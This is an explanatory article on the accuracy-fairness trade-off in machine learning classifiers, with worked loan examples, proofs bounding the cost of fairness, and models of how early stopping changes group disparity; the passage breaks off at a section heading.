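# The accuracy-fairness trade-off in classification and early stopping as a way to control it

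## Group fairness, trade-off curves and early stopping

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, usually two, such as loan applications to approve and those to refuse. Group fairness requires the program to treat demographic groups alike by some statistical measure, for instance by approving men and women at the same rate. Classifiers that meet such a requirement usually make more mistakes than those trained for accuracy alone, which researchers call the accuracy-fairness trade-off. Most modern classifiers learn in many small steps, and both the number of mistakes and the gap between groups change during training. Early stopping means ending training before it has run its full course. It has long been used to limit overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data), and it may also be a way to choose how much accuracy to give up for greater equality between groups.

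### Measuring error and disparity

Suppose a lender has records of 200 past loans, half to people in group A and half to people in group B, and runs a classifier on them to see which loans the classifier would have approved.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 100 | 100 |
| Repaid the loan | 60 | 30 |
| Repaid, and the classifier approves | 54 | 21 |
| Defaulted | 40 | 70 |
| Defaulted, and the classifier approves | 6 | 7 |
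| All approvals | 60 | 28 |

Error is the share of cases that a classifier gets wrong, judged by the recorded labels. This classifier refuses 15 borrowers who repaid (6 in A, 9 in B) and approves 13 who defaulted, so it makes 28 mistakes in 200 cases, an error of 14% or an accuracy of 86%. The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose recorded label is positive, here 60% in A and 30% in B. Recorded labels can be wrong, and a classifier with zero error on them would reproduce any prejudice they contain. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, give the example of hiring data that mark one group as unsuitable regardless of its members' competence.

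Demographic parity requires that groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. The classifier in the loan table approves 60% of A and 28% of B, a disparity of 32 percentage points. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. In the loan table, B's approval rate is 47% of A's.

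*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two measures that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires the classifier to accept people whose true label is positive at the same rate in every group. The classifier approves 54 of the 60 repaying borrowers in A (90%) but 21 of the 30 in B (70%), a gap of 20 points. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The classifier approves 6 of the 40 defaulters in A (15%) and 7 of the 70 in B (10%), a gap of 5 points.

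A perfect classifier, which approved exactly the 90 people who repaid, would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds but miss demographic parity by 30 points, the difference between the groups' base rates. Closing that gap would take 30 deliberate mistakes, since each changed decision moves one group's approval rate by a single point. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for ruling out a perfect classifier, and for letting a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the approval rates match. Their own measures, equal opportunity and equalized odds, get easier to satisfy as the classifier gets more accurate. Low disparity alone does not make a classifier useful, since a lender who refuses everybody satisfies all three measures with an error of 45%.

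### How a fair learner changes training

A typical classifier estimates each applicant's probability of repayment as a score between 0 and 1, and approves applicants who score above a cut-off such as 0.5. The score depends on the model's parameters, of which a neural network may have millions. Gradient descent adjusts them in repeated steps. Each step computes how a small change in each parameter would alter a loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The number of mistakes cannot serve as the loss, because tiny parameter changes usually leave it the same and occasionally make it jump. The usual substitute is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. For a borrower who repaid, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

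A fair learner is a training method whose objective or constraints include disparity as well as error. The simplest kind adds a penalty:

objective(θ) = loss(θ) + λ × disparity(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, and the penalty weight λ sets how much disparity counts relative to error. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Wei and Niethammer (2020) observed in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* that almost all methods that intervene during training amounted to a weighted sum like this one. The disparity term needs a smooth substitute for the same reason error does, and Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) mention the difference between the groups' average scores as one option in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*. With this substitute, the penalty can be zero even when the groups' approval rates differ. If everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B scores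 0.9 and the other half 0.2, the averages are equal and the penalty is zero, but the classifier approves all of A and half of B.

A fair learning algorithm can take a maximum allowed disparity and adjust λ to meet it, instead of fixing λ in advance. Agarwal and colleagues seek the lowest error subject to a limit on each gap, and give each limit a multiplier that serves as λ. Their algorithm alternates between raising the multipliers on the limits that the current classifier breaks and training a new classifier with mistakes weighted according to those multipliers. The result is a mixture of classifiers, from which the system draws one at random for each decision. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the scheme to problems with more than two categories and to several fairness constraints at once.

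Adversarial methods train a second network (the adversary) to predict a person's group from the classifier's output, while the classifier learns to predict the label and make the group harder to predict. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) set the fairness measure by changing the adversary's inputs or training examples. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the classifier's output. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people whose label is positive. At each step, they take the classifier's usual update, remove the part that would help the adversary, and add a term that raises the adversary's loss. On census data about income, they brought the groups to within 1% of equalized odds.

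The fourth family reweights the examples, so that a mistake on one person counts for more than a mistake on another. The weights can be computed from the data before training starts. In the loan table, counting each repaying borrower in B 1.5 times and each in A 0.75 times, with matching corrections for the defaulters, gives both groups a weighted base rate of 45%. The weights can also change during training. Maheshwari and Perrot start with equal weights and, after each step, shift weight from groups that the current model favours to groups that it disadvantages. They derive this method from the constrained problem, where each group has a multiplier that grows by 0.01 times the group's current advantage. With the multipliers held fixed, the objective becomes a weighted sum of group error rates, so in this case at least, constraints and reweighting are the same method.

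Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) varied these settings over 13,110 training runs for *FFB*, a benchmark of fair learners. A larger setting usually gave lower disparity, except in adversarial debiasing, where the results showed no consistent pattern. Hardt and colleagues instead leave training unchanged and give each group its own cut-off in the finished model, a procedure known as threshold adjustment.

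### Checkpoints and patience

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a training run can last for thousands of epochs. Software can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each epoch. Comparing checkpoints reliably requires a validation set of labelled cases that were not used to update the model's parameters. The final measurement uses a separate test set. Early stopping means ending training before the training objective has converged, or keeping a checkpoint from before that point.

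Early stopping commonly uses a patience setting, which *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) defines as the number of consecutive epochs without improvement after which training ends. If patience is 3 and the validation loss over six epochs is 0.60, 0.52, 0.47, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47, training ends after epoch 6, because the last value only ties with the third and a tie does not count as an improvement. The procedure keeps the checkpoint from epoch 3. Had training continued, epoch 9 might have reached 0.44. Running the full schedule and picking the best checkpoint afterwards would find it, but would take more computation. The *early stopping* tool in Keras, a widely used neural network library, keeps the parameters from the last step by default, so the lender would get those from epoch 6 unless they switched on the option to restore the best epoch.

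Early stopping based on validation loss ignores group membership, so it does not control the disparity of the checkpoint the lender keeps. To control disparity, the lender also has to measure it on the validation set, which requires a record of each person's group and enough people in each group. If group B has only 30 repaying borrowers, changing the decision for one of them moves the equal opportunity gap by more than 3 percentage points.

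### Dominance and the three curves

Take four invented models, the first of them the loan classifier from the table, with disparity measured as the gap in approval rates.

| Model | Error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 14% | 32 points |
| Q | 19% | 20 points |
| R | 21% | 24 points |
| S | 22% | 4 points |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both error and disparity and strictly better on at least one. Q dominates R, so there is no reason to use R. None of P, Q and S dominates another, so the choice among them depends on how much error the lender will accept to reduce disparity. These three models form a trade-off curve when plotted with error on one axis and disparity on the other.

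Q lies on the trade-off curve, but no penalty weight selects it. With error standing in for the loss, the penalised objective is 14 + 32λ for P, 19 + 20λ for Q and 22 + 4λ for S, so P has the lowest value for λ below about 0.29 and S has the lowest above it. Wei and Niethammer describe this as a general defect of weighted sums, which miss any stretch where the curve bulges away from the origin. They minimise the larger of the two weighted terms instead of the sum. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing random mixtures of models. Tossing a coin between P and S for each applicant gives an expected error of 18% and a disparity of 18 points (if both models favour the same group), both lower than Q's, though a lender might struggle to defend a coin toss to an applicant.

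The phrase "trade-off curve" can refer to three different things, and much confusion about early stopping comes from mixing them up.

The best achievable curve, also called the Pareto frontier, gives the lowest error that any classifier, however it is trained, could reach at each level of disparity on a given population. It also depends on what the classifier may know about each person. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, derive an explicit formula for the curve and estimate it from the probability that each case has a positive label, without training a fair classifier. Their version assumes the classifier can see each person's group, so a classifier that cannot may be unable to reach it. Taufiq and colleagues study a similar curve restricted to one class of models, which gives the lowest disparity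 available at each accuracy. In the experiments of *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024), standard fair classifiers were considerably less accurate than theory allowed at the same level of fairness.

The measured trade-off curve consists of the undominated pairs among the models actually trained. The usual way to draw one is to train a model for each of many values of the penalty weight λ. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), for example, increases λ in equal steps from zero to a value that nearly satisfies the fairness constraint. Wei and Niethammer space the weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, because equal steps tend to produce clumps of similar models, and then discard the dominated models. Taufiq and colleagues train a single network that takes λ as an extra input, which cuts the computation at least tenfold.

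Such a curve varies with the sample used to estimate it. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated one trained model on two different samples from COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants and reoffending, and got two curves, one of which looked clearly worse than the other for accuracies between 62% and 66%. Because the model was the same, the difference was sampling error. Selecting the undominated models adds a further bias, since some look undominated by chance. *FAIR* (2020) addresses this by selecting the undominated models on validation data and reporting their results on test data.

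The training path is the sequence of error and disparity pairs that one model passes through as it trains. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), on networks pretrained to make predictions from many different tables, shows two such paths, for λ = 0.7 and λ = 25, averaged over ten tasks. Both fair versions had lower disparity than an ordinary model very early in training and kept that advantage, though the curves fluctuated slightly. A training path need not resemble a trade-off curve. It can double back or pass through a long series of models that are not worth using.

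A checkpoint from partway through training is worth keeping if it improves on the trade-offs the lender can already get. Suppose model P, trained for accuracy alone, had an error of 24% and a disparity of 6 points after 5 epochs, 17% and 16 points after 20, and its final 14% and 32 points after 100. The checkpoint from epoch 5 has much lower disparity than the finished model, but S dominates it. Low disparity is easy to achieve at that stage because a model that has learned little gives nearly everyone the same decision. The checkpoint from epoch 20 dominates Q and also beats the coin toss between P and S, so stopping there would move the lender to a better curve. If that checkpoint had instead had an error of 18% and a disparity of 18 points, stopping would only have matched the coin toss, which moves the lender along a curve it already had.

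Which of these happens may depend on the order in which gradient descent learns patterns in the data. It also depends on what the lender compares the checkpoint with. Beating the fully trained version of the same model shows little if a different λ or a pair of group cut-offs would do better for similar effort. The lender also has to choose the checkpoint using validation data, before seeing how any checkpoint performs on the test set.

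## Proofs about the lowest possible cost of fairness

No stopping rule can take a model below the best achievable trade-off curve, so the shape of that curve limits how much any choice of checkpoint could help. Anyone who knew the probability of a positive label for every person could derive the curve exactly. The short derivation explains why the first reductions in disparity usually reduce accuracy only a little and the last ones reduce it more.

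### The best classifier under demographic parity

Here η (eta) is the probability that a person's recorded label is positive, given everything the classifier may know about them, including their group. Approving that person is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and refusing them is a mistake with probability η. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule therefore approves everyone whose η is at least 1/2. Even this rule makes mistakes, since three in ten borrowers with η = 0.7 will default.

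To add demographic parity, code the groups as 0 and 1, with group 1 the one that has the higher approval rate, and write π_a for the share of the population in group a. The quantity to minimise is error + λ × disparity, where disparity is group 1's approval rate minus group 0's. Approving a person instead of refusing them changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2η. It also raises their group's approval rate, by an amount proportional to 1/π_a, because one person makes up more of a small group than of a large one. In group 1 that widens the gap, and in group 0 it narrows it. Approval therefore lowers the total when

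1 − 2η + (2a − 1)λ/π_a < 0

The factor 2a − 1 is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0. Solving for η gives each group its own cut-off:

cut-off for group a = 1/2 + (2a − 1)λ/(2π_a)

Suppose the cut-off rule for some λ above zero leaves a disparity of exactly 5 points. Any other classifier with a disparity of 5 points or less has a penalty no larger than the rule's. If it also made fewer mistakes, its total of errors plus penalty would be lower. That is impossible, because the rule already makes the choice that minimizes this total for each person. So no classifier with that disparity or less has a lower error. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved this for every permitted level of disparity and for a broad class of fairness measures. They used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result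 about the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. Their simplest version assumes that no block of people shares exactly the same η. If many people are exactly at a cut-off, the lender may have to approve some of them at random.

The constraint changes decisions only for people whose η lies between 1/2 and their group's new cut-off. The classifier gives each of them the less likely label, which adds |2η − 1| expected mistakes per person. That is 0.02 for someone with η = 0.51 and 0.8 for someone with η = 0.9.

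A lender would also choose a cut-off of t if a wrongful approval cost t and a wrongful refusal cost 1 − t. Zeng and colleagues use this equivalence to reach, in principle, the same classifier as group cut-offs in two other ways. One weights mistakes differently in each group during training. The other changes how often each combination of group and label appears in the data before training.

### Two groups with evenly spread probabilities

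In an example with two groups of equal size, η is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. Because each group's share is 1/2, the formula moves the two cut-offs by exactly λ, in opposite directions.

| λ | Cut-offs (group 1, group 0) | Approved (group 1, group 0) | Disparity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.500 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 25 points | 28.75% |
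| 0.025 | 0.525, 0.475 | 59.4%, 40.6% | 18.75 points | 28.83% |
| 0.05 | 0.550, 0.450 | 56.3%, 43.8% | 12.5 points | 29.06% |
| 0.075 | 0.575, 0.425 | 53.1%, 46.9% | 6.25 points | 29.45% |
| 0.1 | 0.600, 0.400 | 50%, 50% | 0 | 30.00% |

Exact parity adds 1.25 percentage points of error, while halving the gap adds 0.31 points, a quarter as much. A shift of λ changes the decisions for a share 1.25λ of each group, and each changed decision adds λ expected mistakes on average, so the added error is 1.25λ². Doubling the shift quadruples the added error because it changes twice as many decisions, and each adds twice as many expected mistakes on average.

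With 1,600 applicants, exact parity changes 200 decisions. The lender now refuses 100 people in group 1, of whom 55 would have repaid, and approves 100 people in group 0, of whom 55 will default. For these 100 people in each group, mistakes rise from 45 under the old rule to 55 under the new one, so the 200 changes add 20 mistakes. In the earlier loan example, by contrast, a perfect classifier had to make one deliberate mistake for every decision it changed.

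Zeng and colleagues proved that the best achievable curve is also convex in general for the fairness measures they cover, so removing each further point of disparity loses at least as much accuracy as removing the one before. Choosing between two classifiers with a suitably weighted coin toss, as in the previous section, can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the best curve cannot lie above that line.

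Even when the curve is convex, the first reductions in disparity sacrifice little accuracy only if some people have an η close to 1/2, because the lender can change their decisions with almost no loss of accuracy. If the lender knew every outcome in advance, η would be 0 or 1 for everyone and the curve would be a straight line, so removing the first point of disparity would reduce accuracy as much as removing the last. Measured curves do not always start with a gentle slope either.

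Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier*, describe conditions under which accuracy drops sharply as a classifier approaches full equalized odds. Past a certain point, their fair classifier can be no more accurate than one that applies a single group's best rule to everybody. They conclude that the trade-off curve may not be convex. A steep fall near zero disparity is compatible with convexity, since a convex curve is steepest there. But the curve cannot jump if a lender may mix classifiers at random, because mixing the classifiers on either side of the jump would fill the gap. The jump therefore depends on restricting which classifiers are allowed.

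### Equal opportunity and classifiers that cannot see the group

For equal opportunity, only people whose true label is positive count towards the disparity, and each person has probability η of being one of them. The penalty for approving someone is therefore proportional to η, and the cut-off becomes

cut-off for group a = 1 / (2 − (2a − 1)λ/π_1a)

where π_1a is the share of the whole population that belongs to group a and has a positive label. In the evenly spread example, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts 78.1% of the people in group 1 who would repay and 60.9% of those in group 0. Setting λ to about 0.066 moves the cut-offs to 0.562 and 0.429 and brings both rates to 71.3%. Error rises to 29.3%, so equal opportunity costs 0.56 points where demographic parity cost 1.25. The groups' overall approval rates still differ by 8 points.

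Both formulas assume that the classifier knows each person's group. Lenders are often not allowed to use that information, in which case the rule must use the probability that a person with given characteristics belongs to each group. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) derives an early version of this rule, in which the cut-off is corrected by addition for demographic parity and by multiplication for equal opportunity. With two equal groups and demographic parity, someone who is certainly in group 1 faces the full shift of λ, someone with a 75% chance of being in group 1 faces half of it, and someone with a 50% chance faces none. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the rule to groups defined by several characteristics, such as race and sex. The cut-off then depends on a weighted sum of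 the probabilities that the person belongs to each combination.

### When fairness costs nothing

Demographic parity does not reduce accuracy when the most accurate rule already approves both groups at the same rate. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) expresses this in terms of the cut-off, where a shift of zero means the unconstrained rule was already fair. Equal base rates do not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose 40% of each group would repay, but the lender can identify the repayers in group 0 perfectly and knows nothing useful about anyone in group 1. Everyone in group 1 then has η = 0.4, and the most accurate rule refuses all of them while approving 40% of group 0.

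The quality of the information can matter as much as the base rates. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, give exact conditions for a single score that follows a bell curve within each combination of group and label. Equal opportunity is free, whatever the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake, when three things match across groups:

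- the distance between the average scores of positives and negatives, measured in standard deviations of the positives' scores
- the ratio between the spread of the positives' scores and that of the negatives'
- the base rate

The groups' average scores may differ. If repayers average 70 and defaulters 50 in one group, and 60 and 40 in the other, with the same spread throughout and equal base rates, a lender who knows the group can use a lower cut-off in the second group without losing accuracy. Under the same conditions, the lender can also satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds with no loss.

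Equalized odds also no longer reduces accuracy when prediction is perfect. Demographic parity still does when base rates differ, as in the loan example, because a perfect classifier approves each group at its base rate. Better data can therefore eliminate the accuracy loss from equalized odds, while the loss from demographic parity may grow as predictions improve.

### A lower bound from base rates

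Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, turned this last observation into a bound that holds for every classifier, with no need to know η. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ difference between the base rates

The proof takes a few lines. If 60% of a group would repay and the lender approves 50%, at least 10% of the group must be wrongly refused repayers. In general, a group's error is at least as large as the difference between its approval rate and its base rate. Under demographic parity both groups have the same approval rate, and a single number cannot be close to two base rates that are far apart. Its distances from them add up to at least the difference between them. If the approval rates differ, the bound falls by the size of the gap:

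error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ base-rate difference − disparity

In the loan table from the previous section, the base rates were 60% and 30%, so under exact parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, and at least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more. Because the groups are the same size, the overall error rate must also be at least 15%, or 30 mistakes in 200 cases. A perfect predictor adjusted to satisfy parity would make exactly 30 mistakes, so the bound is tight in this example.

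The bound is much looser when outcomes are hard to predict. In the evenly spread example, the base rates differ by 20 points, so the average error under parity must be at least 10%. The true minimum is 30%, of which 28.75 points would exist without any fairness requirement. The bound is on total error, so it can be far from the extra error that a fairness requirement causes. It also counts both groups equally, whatever their size. If one group makes up 5% of the population, a classifier could concentrate its mistakes in that group and keep its overall error low.

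Zhao and Gordon trained a network with an adversary on Adult, a data set from the 1994 US census. In this data set, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000, so the base rates differ by 19.7 percentage points.

| Weight on the adversary | Disparity | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 0.8 points |
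| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 16.5 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 16.9 points |

Removing most of the disparity raised overall error by less than one point. The heaviest penalty then reduced disparity by another 0.4 points but raised error by a further 3.5 points. This last increase in error might reflect a best achievable curve that is steep near parity, or an adversary so strong that it disrupted training. The bound rises by only 0.4 points between these two rows, so it is too loose to distinguish the two explanations.

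### Estimating the best achievable curve

Locating the curve requires an estimate of η. Sharma, Koç and colleagues assume that each case in a sample comes with a soft label, which gives the probability of a positive label instead of a yes or no. They split the sample in two and use the first part to estimate the groups' shares, which give the cut-offs for any chosen λ. They then apply those cut-offs to the second part and compute the expected error and the disparity directly from the soft labels. For example, if the lender approves someone whose soft label is 0.7, the expected number of mistakes rises by 0.3.

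They then search for the λ that brings disparity close to zero. Disparity never rises as λ increases, so they can start with a range that must contain the answer and keep halving it. For demographic parity, the range runs from 0 to the larger group's share, which is 0.5 in the evenly spread example. The first guess, 0.25, overshoots and leaves group 0 with the higher approval rate. The next guesses are 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.09375, and the last leaves a gap of 1.6 points. Each guess also adds a point to the estimated curve.

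The method's estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows, but the guaranteed rate is slow. For the error estimate to be within one percentage point with 95% probability, the formula requires about 860,000 soft labels in the second part of the sample alone. This is a worst-case figure, and much smaller samples may be enough in practice. An uncertainty of one point would still matter in the evenly spread example, where parity added only 1.25 points of error. The guarantees also assume that λ is fixed in advance, whereas the halving search chooses each new λ using the data.

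Sharma, Koç and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data. The first was artificial, with known probabilities. The second was CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs each labelled by about 50 people. The share of people who chose a label served as the soft label. The photographs have no demographic groups, so they used one division of the images, such as animals versus artefacts, as the label and another as the group. The third was Adult, where a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) supplied the probabilities.

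They compared their estimate with the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, with OxonFair, which tunes cut-offs on validation data, and with Fairret, which adds smooth fairness penalties to the training loss. Averaged over five runs, the estimated curve showed less error at the same disparity than all three methods, and it varied least from run to run. Many of the competing methods also failed to stay close to the lowest possible error even without a fairness requirement. Sharma, Koç and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. If they are right, the fairness requirement does not cause all of the gap between fair learners and the best achievable curve, and stopping training at a better time might reduce the part caused by overfitting.

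The exception was MIFPO, the method from *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, whose demographic parity curve was even lower in almost all cases. According to Sharma, Koç and colleagues, MIFPO solves a substitute problem whose answer is below the true curve, so measuring from it exaggerates how much fair classifiers could improve. This weakens the earlier finding that standard fair classifiers were considerably less accurate than was theoretically possible.

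The estimates from Adult also need caution. Standard fairness data sets record only one outcome per person, so the soft labels have to come from a model. If that model is overconfident and gives scores of 0.95 to people when only 80% of them have positive labels, the method will count 5 expected mistakes per hundred approvals instead of 20, and the estimated curve will be lower than any classifier could reach.

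### Whether biased records create the cost

All these results measure error against recorded labels. Several researchers object that faulty labels cause some, or even all, of the trade-off.

Suppose 60% of the applicants in each of two equal groups are qualified for a job, and a classifier can tell exactly which ones. Past managers recorded every qualified member of group A as suitable, but recorded 60% of the qualified members of group B as unsuitable. A qualified member of B therefore has a recorded η of 0.4. The classifier that best fits the records hires 60% of A and nobody from B. The classifier that best fits them under demographic parity hires the qualified members of both groups.

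| | Error against the records | Error against true qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 12% | 30% |
| Demographic parity | 18% | 0% |

Requiring fairness lowers accuracy by six points when predictions are compared with the records, but it removes every mistake when they are compared with the truth. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a more general result by Blum and Stangl, who started with fair data and then corrupted it by adding wrong labels and removing some members of one group. Under certain conditions, the best fair classifier on the corrupted data was the same as the most accurate classifier on the original data.

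*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) attributes the trade-off to the features. It assumes that the labels are correct but that measurements such as test scores are noisier for the disadvantaged group. For example, suppose the average scores of qualified and unqualified people differ by three standard deviations in the advantaged group and by two in the disadvantaged group. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cut-offs miss 7% of the qualified people in the advantaged group and 16% in the disadvantaged group. Closing that gap requires moving at least one cut-off away from its most accurate position.

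They then prove that for any fair classifier that is less than optimal on the data at hand, there exist ideal data distributions on which it is both fair, in the sense of equal opportunity, and as accurate as possible. They call accuracy on biased data "a problematic measure of performance". They also work out when collecting more features would make the groups easier to classify and so ease the trade-off in practice.

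Wick and colleagues made a similar argument about labels. According to *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025), they simulated fair labels for the test set and found that fairness and accuracy then rose together. Leininger and colleagues explain this by imagining a "fair world" in which race or sex has no causal effect on the outcome, directly or through something else, such as income. Base rates are equal in such a world, and the usual fairness measures no longer conflict with each other or with accuracy.

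To approximate the fair world, they transform the data so that group differences disappear while people keep their rank within their group. For example, someone whose debt is at the 30th percentile of the disadvantaged group gets the debt value at the 30th percentile of the other group. In 25 simulations, they trained classifiers on the untransformed data with increasing fairness penalties. As fairness increased, performance fell on untransformed test data but rose on test data from the simulated fair world.

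They repeated the exercise with 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. A model trained and tested on the original data had a demographic parity gap of 19 points. Models trained and tested on transformed data had gaps of about 1 point. Their AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for the model using the original data.

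Someone who considers the trade-off real can reply that the fair world has no conflict by construction, because the transformation removes the group differences that cause it. They can add that whether it is the right world to test on depends on why the base rates differ. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* explicitly states the required assumption that differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and flawed data collection. The mortgage records do not test that assumption, and they contain only the lenders' decisions, so they cannot show who would have repaid.

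The theorem about ideal distributions has a similar limitation. It shows that a classifier would be both fair and optimal on some population, but this is no evidence that the actual population resembles that one. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that the method Dutta and colleagues propose for finding an ideal distribution has no known efficient solution, and that its guarantee does not easily extend to standard measures such as equal opportunity. They themselves look for the nearest distribution on which fairness does not reduce accuracy, but that distribution need not be the true one either.

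The kind of label also matters a great deal. A manager's rating may reflect the manager more than the employee, whereas a missed loan payment is a fact that costs the lender money. Past discrimination may well explain why someone had less savings and missed the payment. That is a reason for somebody to bear the cost of fairer lending, but it doesn't remove the cost. Dutta and colleagues also find a trade-off on the data people actually have. Their first theorem derives it from the difference between groups in how well the features separate the two labels.

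In the hiring example, the records would look identical if the managers had been right and only 40% of those members of group B were suitable. Parity would then raise the true error rate by six points. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the records, such as a trial period in which the employer hires some people whom the managers would have turned down. The same problem affects early stopping, because checkpoints that reproduce the bias will score better on a validation set drawn from biased records.

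### Ideal classifiers and trained ones

Wang, He and colleagues, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, distinguish between the limit that the data distribution places on every model and how far a trained model falls short of that limit. The proofs concern only the limit. Suppose a trained model in the evenly spread example has an error of 33% and a disparity of 20 points. The lowest achievable error at that disparity is 28.8%, so more than four points of the model's error come from imperfect training or too little data. A better model could reduce both error and disparity, so experiments in which a change to training improves both do not contradict the proofs.

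A classifier can reach the first part of the curve, where fairness improves with little loss of accuracy, only if its scores identify the borderline cases. A network that has memorised its training labels gives nearly every training case a score close to 0 or 1, so almost nobody appears borderline and changing any decision appears to sacrifice a lot of accuracy. A less thoroughly trained network may rank people less accurately but give scores that better reflect its uncertainty.

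The best achievable curve also does not show how a classifier changes during training. Each point on it is a finished classifier, and the points are ordered by the penalty weight λ. A network that has learned nothing and refuses everyone has zero disparity and an error of 50% in the evenly spread example, 20 percentage points worse than the best classifier with zero disparity. As the network learns, it might approach the curve near the low-disparity end and then follow it, or stay far above it until late in training.

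## Mathematical models of what is learned first

The stopping time affects disparity because gradient descent learns some patterns in the data sooner than others. If the patterns that separate the groups come late in training, stopping early leaves them out of the model. If gradient descent learns them first, stopping early leaves out other patterns, and the disparity remains. A model with two features is enough to show both cases.

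### Fast and slow features

Suppose a lender scores each applicant by adding two features, each multiplied by a weight. The merit feature, such as a payment record, has the same average in both groups. The proxy feature, such as a postcode, has averages that differ by 0.5, so the disparity, meaning the difference between the groups' average scores, is 0.5 times the proxy weight. Both features help predict repayment, and the loss is lowest when both weights equal 1.

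With squared loss and uncorrelated features, each weight w adds (s/2)(w − w*)² to the lowest possible loss, where w* is the weight's best value and s is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from w*. A feature that varies a lot between people has a high curvature. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If it starts from zero, each weight follows

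w(t) = w*(1 − e^(−st))

where t is the number of steps times the step size. A weight with s = 1 covers 63% of the distance to its best value by t = 1, and one with s = 0.1 needs until t = 10.

| Model | Merit weight | Proxy weight | Disparity | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow proxy (merit s = 1, proxy s = 0.1), stopped at t = 5 | 0.993 | 0.393 | 0.197 | 0.018 |
| Fast proxy (merit s = 0.1, proxy s = 1), stopped at t = 5 | 0.393 | 0.993 | 0.497 | 0.018 |
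| Either, fully trained | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |

With a slow proxy, stopping at t = 5 removes three fifths of the disparity. This is close to the best trade-off available to this kind of model, because the merit weight has nearly reached its final value and no other pair of weights with the same disparity would have a noticeably lower loss. With a fast proxy, early stopping gives a worse trade-off, and the same increase in loss removes less than 1% of the disparity. For that loss, the lender could have kept the merit weight at 1 and lowered the proxy weight to 0.81, which would have given a disparity of 0.40.

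If the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, halving both weights changes the squared loss but not the classification error, because the decisions depend only on the ratio between the weights. At t = 5, the model with the fast proxy weights the proxy 2.5 times as heavily as merit, whereas the fully trained model weights them equally. Suppose the groups are the same size, the features follow bell curves within each group, and the proxy averages 0.25 in one group and −0.25 in the other. The fully trained model then has a gap in approval rates of 19 percentage points. Stopping at t = 5 reduces the gap to 8 points if the proxy is slow but increases it to 20 if the proxy is fast.

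Real features are usually correlated, so gradient flow learns combinations of them. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with merit but adds nothing to the prediction once merit is known, so its best weight is 0. Both features have s = 1. Gradient flow learns the weight on their sum at speed 1.8 and the weight on their difference at speed 0.2. The proxy's weight therefore rises to 0.34 at about t = 1.4, which gives a disparity of 0.17, and then falls, bringing the disparity down to 0.03 by t = 10. A lender who stopped at t = 1.4 would have a model that still uses the proxy, an effect that further training would have mostly removed.

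### Early stopping as regularisation

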